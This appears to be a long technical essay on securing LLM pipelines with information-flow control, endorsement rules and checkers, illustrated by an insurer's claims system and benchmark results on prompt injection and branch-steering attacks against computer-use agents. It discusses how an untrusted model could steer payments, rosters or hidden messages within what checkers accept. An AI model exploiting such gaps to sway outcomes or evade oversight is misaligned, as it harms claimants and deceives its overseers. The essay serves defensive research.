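The third program fails because the model controls the condition. A run with a confidence of 60 makes no payment, but a confidence of 95 would have led to one. The run at 60 contains no endorsement that would permit this difference.

An insurer that endorsed only the amount would have written the third program. The checked endorsement of category, amount and confidence passes because it includes the confidence. The model's output can still determine whether a claim is paid automatically or sent for review, so robustness makes the programmer declare the model's influence but does not reduce it.

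### Nonmalleable information flow

An untrusted party can also supply a value that it can't read. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, describe a sealed-bid auction in which Alice's bid is secret, but the labels let Bob's program compute with it as long as the result stays secret. Bob sets his bid to Alice's bid plus one. He knows neither number when he bids, but the auctioneer endorses his bid and declares him the winner at the lowest possible price. Earlier languages with endorsement accepted this program.

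The remedy is transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. In the auction, this means labelling each bid so that only the bidder and the auctioneer can use it, which prevents Bob's program from copying Alice's bid. Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone who can't read an encrypted message can still turn it into an encrypted version of a related message.

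Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, found a simpler definition. They call it mauling when an attacker changes data as a function of other data, including data the attacker can't see. A program *p* has nonmalleable information flow if

for every attacker *A* there is an attacker *A*′ who cannot maul, such that *p* behaves the same with *A* as with *A*′.

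Behaviour here includes the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker manages to leak. Other properties follow the same pattern with a different *A*′:

| Property | What the weaker attacker *A*′ can do |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | Nothing |
| Robust declassification | Read public data |
| Transparent endorsement | Set untrusted data to values of its own |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Read public data, and set untrusted data to values of its own |

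The older definition depended on where endorsements appear in the code. It rejected even a version of the flawed auction that always returns 0, which leaves Bob nothing to gain. The new definition accepts that version because it depends only on the program's behaviour.

The insurer's model writes its own numbers, so it has no way to submit a value it can't read. That would change if the insurer adopted hidden variables like those in FIDES and used one to store each claim's confidential reserve, the sum set aside to settle it. The model could then put the variable's name in the amount field, and the checker would endorse and pay a figure the model had never read. Transparent endorsement forbids this by requiring that the source of a value be able to read it. The model can read a number it wrote itself, so the rule doesn't stop it from writing 900 on a £150 claim.

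### The endorse rule in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues include an endorse command in LLMbda, their language for agents. Its labels have an integrity part, which may contain U for untrusted, and a secrecy part, which may contain S for secret. The command takes a target label and a value, and works out the label of the result in three steps:

1. Take the integrity part from the target label.
2. Take the secrecy part from the value's existing label.
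3. Join the result with the program-counter label.

With a fully trusted and public target, the rule gives these results:

| Label on the value | Program-counter label | Label after endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| U | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| S | Trusted, public | S |
| U and S | Trusted, public | S |
| U | U | U |

Step 2 prevents anyone from using endorsement to publish a secret. Under step 3, no endorsement can make a value more trusted than the context the command runs in. If an attacker's text ends up as code, it runs in an untrusted context, so its endorsements have no effect.

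The floor also catches a natural mistake. A programmer might test that an amount is valid and endorse it inside the branch. But the test reads an untrusted value, so the branch is an untrusted context and the endorsement does nothing. The programmer has to endorse a copy first and test the copy:

```
copy = endorse(amount)
if copy <= 900:
    result = copy
else:
    result = amount
```

If the test fails, the program continues with the original amount, which is still labelled U. This matches Askarov and Myers's rule that a checked endorsement treats its variables as trusted during the test.

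The rule removes an obstacle that the noninterference theorem left for the insurer, so the payment tool can require a trusted amount and still pay claims. If the insurer labels the prompt U because it distrusts the model, the floor also disables any endorsement the model writes. The insurer's own code therefore runs the model in a side conversation, stays in a trusted context and endorses the amount itself.

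The floor has a weakness when endorsements follow one another. If a program endorses some text and later runs code built from it, that code runs in a trusted context, so its own endorsements work again. Garby and colleagues offer a wrapper that tags each endorsed value and refuses to endorse any value that already has a tag. They also stop the parser from accepting the ordinary endorse command in generated code. They have not yet formally defined what the wrapper guarantees.

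### Insulated noninterference

Garby and colleagues do prove a result about endorsement, called insulated noninterference. It concerns an observer who can see public data, trusted or untrusted. The theorem states that changing the secrets leaves the probabilities of what this observer sees compatible in the usual sense, with the same allowance for runs that never finish. This holds however an attacker chooses the untrusted inputs and however the program endorses them.

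The theorem lets the designer divide labels into a part that endorsement can change and a part that it can't. The theorem guarantees nothing if endorsement can change the whole label, and it becomes ordinary noninterference if endorsement can change none of it.

Under the usual division, the theorem could help an insurer keep one claimant's medical records out of another claimant's letter. It does not apply to whether the insurer pays £150 or £900, because the size of a payment is a matter of integrity.

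### The AgentDojo banking results

Garby and colleagues tested the practical effect with RANDORI, an agent written in LLMbda. A planning model writes a program for the user's task, including any endorsements. It practises on made-up data, then writes the final version before it receives any real data. While the program runs, the same model reads untrusted text in an isolated conversation without tools.

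They ran every combination of AgentDojo's 16 banking user tasks and 9 attacks three times. They also reran CaMeL with its security policies on and off. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs a step that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program in advance usually defeats it. The last column covers the other 47 pairs, where the program could in principle carry out the attack. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

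| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Harder attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75% ± 18.9) | 281 of 432 (65% ± 6.7) | 139 of 141 (90–99.8%) |
| RANDORI | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 (75% ± 20.0) | 274 of 432 (63.4% ± 6.8) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (64.6% ± 22.0) | 257 of 432 (59.5% ± 6.2) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
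| RANDORI, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 (62.5% ± 24.2) | 260 of 432 (60.2% ± 7.2) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 (54.2% ± 23.3) | 243 of 432 (56.2% ± 6.8) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7% ± 23.4) | 96 of 135 (71.1% ± 7.7) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8% ± 21.4) | 104 of 144 (72.2% ± 7.4) | 138 of 141 (88.9–99.6%) |
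| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 70 of 233 (30% ± 8.1) | 134 of 134 (92.4–100%) |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 148 of 357 (41.5% ± 7.9) | 141 of 141 (92.4–100%) |

Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and its figures under attack count only those that did.

Without endorsement, RANDORI completed six fewer runs with Qwen3.7-plus and five fewer with MiMo-v2.5. The intervals extend 20 points or more on either side, so the totals alone can't show that endorsement helps. The tasks themselves are better evidence, because three of the sixteen require the agent to read a file and act on what it says. This is impossible without endorsement if the file is untrusted and the action requires trusted data. Two of those three tasks are difficult even with endorsement, which keeps the gap in completed runs small.

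CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. RANDORI did about twice as well as CaMeL with policies on, but it enforces only a subset of those policies. Endorsement can explain only part of the difference, because RANDORI completed 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5 even without endorsement, compared with CaMeL's 18.

Attacks succeeded in 2 of RANDORI's 1,296 attacked runs with endorsement across all three models. Both involved GPT-5.2 and the same task and attack. The user asks the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The program endorses what it reads and pays the attacker. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control can't prevent this, since the user told the agent to trust the file. They note that without endorsement, both the attack and the user's task fail.

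The insurer is in this position on every claim, because it reads a document from someone who wants money and pays roughly what the document says. The failure that was rare in the benchmark is therefore routine in the claims pipeline.

### Whether endorsement empties the guarantee

A sceptic could say that endorsement removes all the protection noninterference was meant to provide. The program `payment = endorse(amount)` passes the robustness test, but the model can still set the payment to any value. Passing the test seems to prove very little if a programmer can make any violation acceptable by adding `endorse`.

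The usual defence of marking endorsements explicitly is that reviewers then know where to look, and theorems support this. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that if changing an untrusted input changes anything a trusted observer can see, the program must have relabelled data derived from that input. A program that never endorses untrusted data therefore has noninterference for integrity, and in other programs any influence passes through an endorsement.

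Kanniwadi and Myers compare a real attacker, which can change any untrusted variable before any step of the program, with a weaker one that can act only at the relabelling commands. There, the weaker attacker may set the value that an endorsement is about to accept and read what the program deliberately makes public. They prove that, for any program that passes their type checker, the real attacker can achieve nothing that the weaker one cannot, and they checked the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant. Programmers had long assumed that reviewing the relabelling commands was enough, but no one had stated that assumption formally.

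This helps the insurer because a reviewer can start from the endorsement of the category, amount and confidence, and ask what happens if an adversary picks all three. The reviewer doesn't have to read the whole checker for ways a model might affect a payment.

The list is complete only if something enforces it. In ordinary Python, a validated record carries no label, and nothing shows that it was endorsed. CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted after inserting it into a string, which was an unlisted endorsement. Even a deliberate exception can be hard to audit if it is a general rule rather than a command in the code. Garby and colleagues make this complaint about FIDES's option to admit answers from a small set of values, because a reviewer looking at one run can't tell an intended exception from a leak.

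Whoever writes the list must also be trusted. In RANDORI, the planning model writes the endorsements before it sees any hostile data, which is reasonable if such data is the only threat. But an untrusted model could endorse anything, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops a careless planner from endorsing too freely. In the claims pipeline, the insurer's staff must therefore write the endorsements, and the code must reject any that come from the model.

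The sceptic is still right about the payment itself. A complete list shows that the insurer accepts the amount the model gave, but checking that amount means going back to the scan.

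## Facts and formulas the model supplies to the checker

The insurer's payout formula, `min(amount, caps[category])`, is exact, but the model supplies both the amount and the category, so the result is no more trustworthy than those two inputs.

A claim form for a burst pipe gives a total of £340, and the correct category has a cap of £600. The table shows how the checker handles the claim when the model reads the amount correctly and when it misreads the 3 as a 5.

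| Step | Model outputs 340 | Model outputs 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output well formed? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the confidence at least 90? | Yes (95) | Yes (95) |
| Cap for the category | £600 | £600 |
| Smaller of amount and cap | £340 | £540 |
| Destination | Account on file | Account on file |

The second time, the insurer overpays by £200, and rerunning the calculation would not reveal the error. Nor would a different formula help if it used only the model's output and the table of caps. If the model produces the same output for a £340 claim and a £540 claim, the formula pays the same sum on both, so at least one payment is wrong. To pay both correctly, the checker needs information about the claim that doesn't come through the model.

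### How often extracted fields are wrong

Many companies use a model to extract fields from documents, then make the decision with a rules engine, which is code that applies the company's conditions to those fields. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, tested five models on insurance claims that they wrote to resemble scanned forms and intake notes. Each claim had four main fields, which contained details such as the policy number and the estimated damage. GPT-5 got 76.7% of the fields right but only 30% of the claims entirely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 77.5% and 40%. Small error rates add up when a decision needs several fields. If errors were independent, a model with 76.7% accuracy would get all four fields right about 35% of the time.

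Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells a tool for detecting such errors, and the models they tested are now old. Newer systems do better. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents in June and July 2026. Each system's F1 score combines the share of expected values it found with the share of the values it returned that were correct. On documents of up to ten pages, eight systems scored above 90%. The best, at 96.6%, is a product of LlamaIndex, where Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues work. Some of the others did much worse on long documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 87.9% on short documents to 27.9% on those over 50 pages, where systems tended to leave out whole records.

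The insurer's forms are short, but if the model got the category and the amount each right 96.6% of the time, and its errors were independent, about 670 of the 10,000 claims a year would still have at least one of the two wrong. The typical mistakes on dense forms are also hard to detect with code. A system may fill in a field that the form leaves blank, or put a date or amount in the wrong field, where its format is still correct.

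Some failures are easy to catch. Ferguson and Pennington (2026), whose benchmark is also called *ExtractBench*, found that no model they tested could produce valid output for a financial schema with 369 fields. A schema check would reject all of that output, but it would accept £540 on the burst-pipe claim.

### Plausible values and independent values

In an example from Goh and Mueller's paper, an invoice gives a date of 12 February 2024 and a total of $1,530.00, but the extracted record gives 31 February and $1,530.50. A format check can reject the date because February never has 31 days, but it can't detect the wrong total because $1,530.50 is a valid amount.

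A value that passes a check like this is plausible, but it still depends on the model. Builders often mistake plausibility for independence, especially when the check involves a lot of arithmetic.

Totals are one example of facts the model supplies to the checker. In *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract seven volumes of budget tables from the Indian state of Karnataka. They had no correct dataset to compare with, so they tested whether items added up to the printed totals and whether totals from two different tables matched. About 80% of the sums and 96% of the matches passed, or 84% of all 2,311 checks. A person could then inspect the pages and rows where checks failed.

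Items that add up to the stated total are good evidence against accidental errors, because one misread digit will usually break the sum, but they don't show that an untrusted model copied the figures correctly, because the model supplies both the items and the total. If the burst-pipe form lists £200 for labour and £140 for parts, the model can output £300, £240 and a total of £540, which passes the check. Comparing two pages has the same weakness if one model reads both.

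In *From Chaos to Automation*, a 2025 paper on invoice processing, the system extracted the correct bank account number only 80% of the time. It often confused the digit 0 with the letter O. The two check digits in international account numbers expose nearly all such errors, but an untrusted model could still pass the check with someone else's valid account number. Some of the invoices also had several figures labelled "total amount". Even if the checker confirmed that a figure appears on the page, the model could still choose which one to report.

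A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues compared systems from different model families when they built their answer key, because systems from the same family share mistakes. But two models reading the same scan can both misread a smudged digit, and a hostile claimant can try to mislead both.

To make the amount independent, the insurer needs a record that the model can't write. Suppose the plumber sends the insurer a digitally signed invoice that includes the claim number and the amount as data. The code verifies the signature, finds the invoice by claim number and reads the amount itself. The model's figure then has no effect on the amount that enters the formula. Three details matter:

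- The code must take the amount from the signed data. If the model reads it from a signed PDF, the signature protects the PDF but not the model's reading of it.
- The key must be trusted. If the model supplies the invoice number, it can pick a genuine £900 invoice that belongs to another claim.
- The code should use the record's amount directly. If it only checks that the model's figure is within 10% of the invoice, the model can still choose any payment from £306 to £374.

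| Check on the amount | Error it catches | What an untrusted model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Malformed or extreme values | Output any other value |
| Items add up to the total | Most single misread digits | Invent items that add up |
| A second model agrees | Mistakes the models don't share | Output a false figure the second model also gives |
| Within 10% of a signed invoice | Large errors | Choose any figure within the 10% |
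| Code reads the signed invoice for this claim | Any misreading by the model | Nothing, as far as the amount is concerned |

A signature proves who issued the invoice and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the pipe burst, so the insurer now trusts the plumber instead of the model. That may be better, since the insurer can audit a plumber or stop working with one. The model still chooses the category, and therefore the cap, unless the code also takes the category from a trusted record. Many claims will have no signed record, so the insurer has to rely on plausibility or pay someone to investigate.

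### Translating text into logic

In another common design, a model translates text into logic and a solver decides. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. It tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give fuller results in a later version of the paper. The procedure has four steps:

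1. In advance, a model translates the policy document, passage by passage, into variables and logical rules. The service merges these into one policy model, which experts can test and correct.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, several models each translate the question and answer into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*, using the policy's variables.
3. The service compares the translations and scores how far they agree.
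4. A solver, which is a program that can decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions is consistent, tests whether *C* follows from *P* and the rules. If it does, the answer is "valid".

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a full-time employee who asks about parental leave after 18 months in the job. The policy grants leave to full-time staff after 12 months, so the solver confirms that the employee is eligible. It would also confirm this for someone who had worked there for 8 months if the model wrote 18 when translating the text into logic. AWS states that the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is correct, and that the translation may contain errors.

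A correct translation can also omit the fact that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service also validates manipulated content as it arrives, so AWS recommends separate filters for prompt injection.

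### What repeated translation adds

The agreement score in step 3 is a fraction. If *k* models produce translations *T*, the confidence in a pair (*P*, *C*) is

(the number of *T* that imply "if *P* then *C*" and do not imply "not *P*") / *k*.

The second condition is needed because a translation that contradicts *P* implies "if *P* then *C*" for every *C*. By default, the service uses three models and requires all three to agree.

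An and colleagues tested this on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each. Their main measure is soundness, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals.

| | One translation | Three that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 317 | 169 |
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 10 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |
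| Share of valid answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |

About one approval in eighteen was wrong despite a soundness of 99.4%, because soundness does not measure the share of approvals that are right. A checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%, so An and colleagues also report how many valid answers get through. Most of the improvement from repetition came from approving about half as many answers. At the error rate before repetition, 179 approvals would have included 14 wrong ones, so agreement between the models removed only about four more.

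These figures are for policy models that no person had corrected. In a small case study, several hours of work on the model of an airline's refund policy raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 62 tests and cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0. About two thirds of the tests were available during that work, so the result may somewhat overstate the improvement.

Voting among translations can also select the wrong reading. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, had a model translate an AWS rule that all methods in a certain service must have logging enabled. Four of the ten translations meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", and three meant "there is at least one method, and they all have logging". A vote selects the first reading, which accepts a configuration with no methods and no logging. AWS counts that configuration as a violation. Across 20 rules on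 which the translations disagreed, voting chose too weak a formula for 5.

Acar and Goldweber's own method orders the candidates from strict to lenient and asks a model at each step whether it is safe to move to a more lenient one. It made no unsafe choices on the same 20 rules, but at least 3 on a larger set of 152. The method works only if the model never wrongly accepts a step. An untrusted model could accept every step, just as it could make three translations agree if it wrote all of them.

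### Formal statements that differ from the intended ones

The solver's verdict alone can't reveal a bad translation. For *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 machine-written translations of logic problems. In 260 of them, the formula was not equivalent to the reference but the solver gave the expected verdict. Reversing a "greater than" sign, for example, may leave a set of conditions satisfiable. Singh and colleagues prove that if a right and a wrong translation have the same verdict, any score computed only from the verdict is the same for both. They propose a trained model that also uses the problem and the formula. It separates good translations from bad ones well, but its output is also untrusted.

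Lean, the proof checker, can also accept a mathematical statement that has been translated wrongly. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those did not match the original. One of the original statements was that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The translation looks the same, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

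Letting the agent see Lean's error messages made far more statements compile, but nearly half of the gain came from statements that the paper's automatic judges rejected as unfaithful. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows one way this happens. Experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, which are the steps the check most needs to catch. Often the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system had corrected it so that the step would compile. A model that reads claim forms could similarly adjust a figure so that the total adds up.

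Newer models make fewer accidental translation errors. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and an automatic judge rejected 54 of the models' well-formed translations. A review by two AI models attributed only 4 of those rejections to translation errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the true number of errors may be higher. Fewer accidental errors help an insurer worried about mistakes, but they don't limit what an untrusted model could write.

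A policy sometimes has no single correct translation into logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports removing 48% of the data in several benchmarks for translating requirements into logic, after a review found ambiguities and inconsistencies. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a separate label for cases where reasonable readings of the source lead to different judgments. If the model translates an ambiguous policy, it decides by default what the policy means.

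### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker can prevent an untrusted model from getting a false statement accepted. Suppose a person writes a statement and all the definitions it uses, and the model writes the proof. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. If the kernel has no bugs and the axioms are sound, any proof it accepts establishes the theorem, no matter which proof the model chose. The model can still fail to find a proof or withhold one.

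Lean lets a file declare new axioms and use `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, so the surrounding code must reject proofs that use either. It must also prevent the model from changing the statement or the definitions. A model that could redefine "valid claim" to cover every claim could easily prove that the insurer pays only valid claims.

The remaining influence therefore lies with whoever writes the statement and definitions. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Roughly, there is a point *x* in the set such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y*. If the translator swaps the quantifiers, the conclusion becomes "for every *y* there is an *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)". This is true of any function, because *x* can be *y*. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and later proofs could cite the result as if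 it were the real theorem. A person who can read the statement can catch this error without reading any proof. However, even a correct specification may allow several different answers.

The insurer could ask a model to prove that the payout never exceeds the category's cap, whatever the amount. A member of staff could check the one-line statement, and nobody would have to read the proof. The theorem would hold for the burst-pipe claim at both £340 and £540.

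## Choosing among results the checker accepts

Even if the checker reads only correct facts and applies exactly the rules the insurer intended, the model can still influence the outcome when those rules allow more than one result.

### One answer or many

A specification is functional if it allows exactly one result, *y* = *f*(*x*), for each trusted input *x*. It is relational if it allows every *y* that satisfies some condition *R*(*x*, *y*). The set of accepted results, *A*(*x*), has one member under a functional specification and can have many under a relational one.

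Suppose the checker forwards the model's output if it belongs to *A*(*x*) and rejects it otherwise. Two short proofs show how much the kind of specification matters.

- **Functional.** Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be two outputs that the checker accepts for the same *x*. Both belong to *A*(*x*), whose only member is *f*(*x*), so *u*₁ = *f*(*x*) = *u*₂. The model can't affect an accepted result, only whether one arrives.
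- **Relational.** Let *A*(*x*) contain two different results, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The model can output either, and the checker will pass it on. Two runs with the same trusted input then end differently, so noninterference fails. Every member of *A*(*x*) is a reachable outcome, and the base-2 logarithm of the size of *A*(*x*) bounds the model's influence over an accepted result in bits.

Sorting a list of numbers has a functional specification, meaning that each input has only one correct output. The output must contain the same numbers in ascending order, so a model given 340, 150 and 900 can pass the check only by returning 150, 340, 900.

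The specification becomes relational if the insurer sorts whole claims by amount, because claims for equal amounts can go in any order. Four claims for £900 each can go in 24 different orders. If the insurer pays claims in sorted order and the day's budget runs out partway through these four, the model's ordering determines which claimants wait.

Scheduling usually leaves much more room. Suppose the insurer asks a model for a weekly roster of its three claims reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cal. One person covers each day from Monday to Saturday, and each works two days. There are 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 valid rosters, and Ana works on Saturday in 30 of them. If the model always chooses from the other 60, Ana never works a Saturday, yet every roster passes. If the rosters were chosen at random, the odds against her having 52 Saturdays off in a row would be more than a billion to one. The insurer could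 detect the pattern by looking at a year of rosters together, but not by checking each week's roster separately.

Ordinary software can favour people in the same way without anyone intending it. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) describes a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. The school has four equally good ways to fill its places: it can take the three single applicants, or the twins and any one of the others. Two leading commercial solvers, on their default settings, always returned the three single applicants, so the twins never got in.

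### Certifying algorithms

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. For an input *x*, a certifying algorithm returns its output *y* with a witness *w*, extra data that lets a simple program confirm the output. The definition in *GraphTrials* (2024), which follows McConnell and colleagues, requires a simple proof that a valid witness establishes *y* = *f*(*x*).

Suppose a model is asked to find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18. It returns 6 with the witness (−1, 1), because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum equals 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 also divides that sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The checker doesn't have to search for the answer or rely on the model's method.

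This is the best case for a guarded pipeline. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) removes most of the remaining doubt by proving that the checkers always finish and accept exactly the valid witnesses. It was meant to protect users from bugs, but the guarantee holds equally against an untrusted model.

The witness can still vary. The pair (2, −1) also works for 12 and 18, since 2 × 12 − 1 × 18 = 6. The choice has no effect if the code discards the witness after checking it, but if the code forwards the witness to another program, the model can encode a message in its choice.

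A certificate also doesn't reduce the outputs a specification allows to just one. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) defines a certificate as proof that the output satisfies a stated condition, and several outputs may satisfy it. Suppose there are two claims, one of them for £900, and Ana and Ben can each review either one, but not both. A certificate can prove that no assignment covers more than two claims, but two different assignments cover both, so the model still determines who reviews the £900 claim.

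### Harmless variation and a chooser with aims

People often leave a choice open in a specification because they think it doesn't matter. This is reasonable if the choice depends on chance or on how a programmer happened to write a loop, but less safe if whoever makes the choice prefers a particular outcome.

Researchers in formal methods call this the refinement problem. A program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. Refinement preserves any property of the form "every run satisfies φ", because removing some of the allowed runs can't introduce a bad one. But many definitions of security are possibilistic, meaning they concern the set of possible outputs. A typical one requires this set to be the same whatever the secret is, and removing runs can break that requirement.

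*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives an example with a malicious developer. The specification requires a function that lists a system's user accounts, but it leaves the order open. The developer writes a program that compares the administrator's password with a guess and orders the list according to the result.

| | Password below the guess | Password not below the guess |
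|---|---|---|
| Orders the specification allows | Any | Any |
| Order the program returns | Ascending | Descending |

Every list the program returns is correct, so the developer can deliver the program with a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification. But each call also reveals whether the password is below the guess. Someone who halves the remaining range each time can find one password among a million in 20 calls.

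The same thing happens with integrity when the model reads untrusted data instead of a secret. The staffing rules alone determine the 90 valid rosters. Suppose the model has read a message asking it to keep Ana's Saturdays free. The message doesn't change the accepted set, but it does change which roster the model picks. An auditor who confirmed only that untrusted data can't change the accepted set would miss this influence.

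*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces the problem to a 1989 result by Jacob, and describes writing an implementation as choosing a scheduler that makes every choice the specification leaves open. In a guarded pipeline, the model acts as that scheduler when it chooses among the results the checker accepts. Askarov and Myers raise the same objection to an earlier definition of robustness, which was possibilistic because it treated an endorsed value as an arbitrary choice.

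Proofs can account for this. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) replaces the possibilistic property with a probability in a guessing game, and a refinement never lowers the probability that the property holds. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) warns that even a method strong enough for fully isolated components may accept an insecure program when the policy permits some information to pass, as a guarded pipeline's policy does by design.

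Gaps in a specification cause more trouble than loose conditions. Jaeger and Hardin specify a function that returns the first item of a list but don't say what happens if the list is empty, so a malicious program can return a secret in that case. If the insurer's roster rules omit public holidays, the checker accepts every possible assignment for a holiday, including one that schedules nobody.

### Plans that branch on what a model reports

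A plan fixed in advance is also a relational specification if it contains branches, because it allows several sequences of actions and doesn't fix which one runs. In CaMeL, untrusted data can't add an action to the program, but it can determine which branch of an `if` statement runs.

This matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues built one such agent, CaMeL-NOVA, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Its planner never sees the screen, so it has to plan in advance for login pages, cookie notices and failed clicks. While the plan runs, a separate perception model looks at the screen, and its reports determine which branches of the plan are taken. The table compares these plans with those that CaMeL wrote for AgentDojo, where tools return structured data.

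| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's output | 1.9 | 24.2 |

The plans were good enough to be useful. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, 30 of which it marks as successes automatically. On the other 339, with one attempt each, a small model called UI-TARS completed 60 when it ran the computer alone, and CaMeL-NOVA completed 51. Over all 369 tasks, UI-TARS alone completed 24.4% in one attempt and CaMeL-NOVA completed 29.0% within three. The drop was larger for stronger models. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed alone, CaMeL-NOVA completed 31 in one attempt and 62 within five.

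In what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an attacker uses false observations to select a branch that the plan already contains. In their main example, an advert imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step to dismiss such notices, so the agent is following the plan correctly when it clicks the advert and lands on the attacker's website.

Two tested defences add redundancy. In one, a model compares the proposed click with the page's underlying code. The other adds an independent model that checks the screenshot.

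| | Page code | Page code and second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fake notices caught | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms on harmless tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Model cost for 17 tasks (without either, $5.40) | $11.57 | $18.37 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the second defence was tested against a more flexible kind of advert that can also alter the page's code. The rates are rough because each is based on ten attacks, but both defences clearly missed many of them. A separate attack, which made small changes to an advert's pixels, got past both defences. It led the perception model to click the wrong link and give a plausible reason for the click.

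The fixed plan still limits the damage. An attacker can't cause a bank transfer unless the user's task already includes one, and even then must falsify at least two observations consistently, such as the recipient and the confirm button. Foerster and colleagues reasonably consider this a serious obstacle for an outsider who controls one advert, but an untrusted perception model supplies every observation and can easily make them agree.

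### Limiting what each branch may do

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, accept that a false observation may select a branch, and restrict what the agent can do once it gets there. Their system, COBRA, works in four steps:

1. A planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
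2. Before the program runs, the planner attaches limits to each branch. These cover the sites it may contact, the operations it may perform and the values it may send.
3. While the program runs, ordinary code works out which limits apply to the current branch. Permissions from one branch expire when the program leaves it.
4. Another piece of code checks each outgoing web request or tool call against those limits and blocks any that break them.

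The last step checks requests because the same click might open a preview or submit a payment, and the request it causes shows which.

Zingrillo and colleagues wrote STEER-Bench to test COBRA. Its 101 tasks yield 199 attack cases. Two existing kinds of agent could attempt 74 of those cases. ReAct agents have no isolation and choose each action after looking at the screen.

| Agent | Successful attacks |
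|---|---|
| ReAct | 67 of 74 (90.5%) |
| CaMeL-NOVA | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |
| COBRA with the relevant protection switched off | 174 of 199 (87.4%) |
| COBRA | 0 of 199 |

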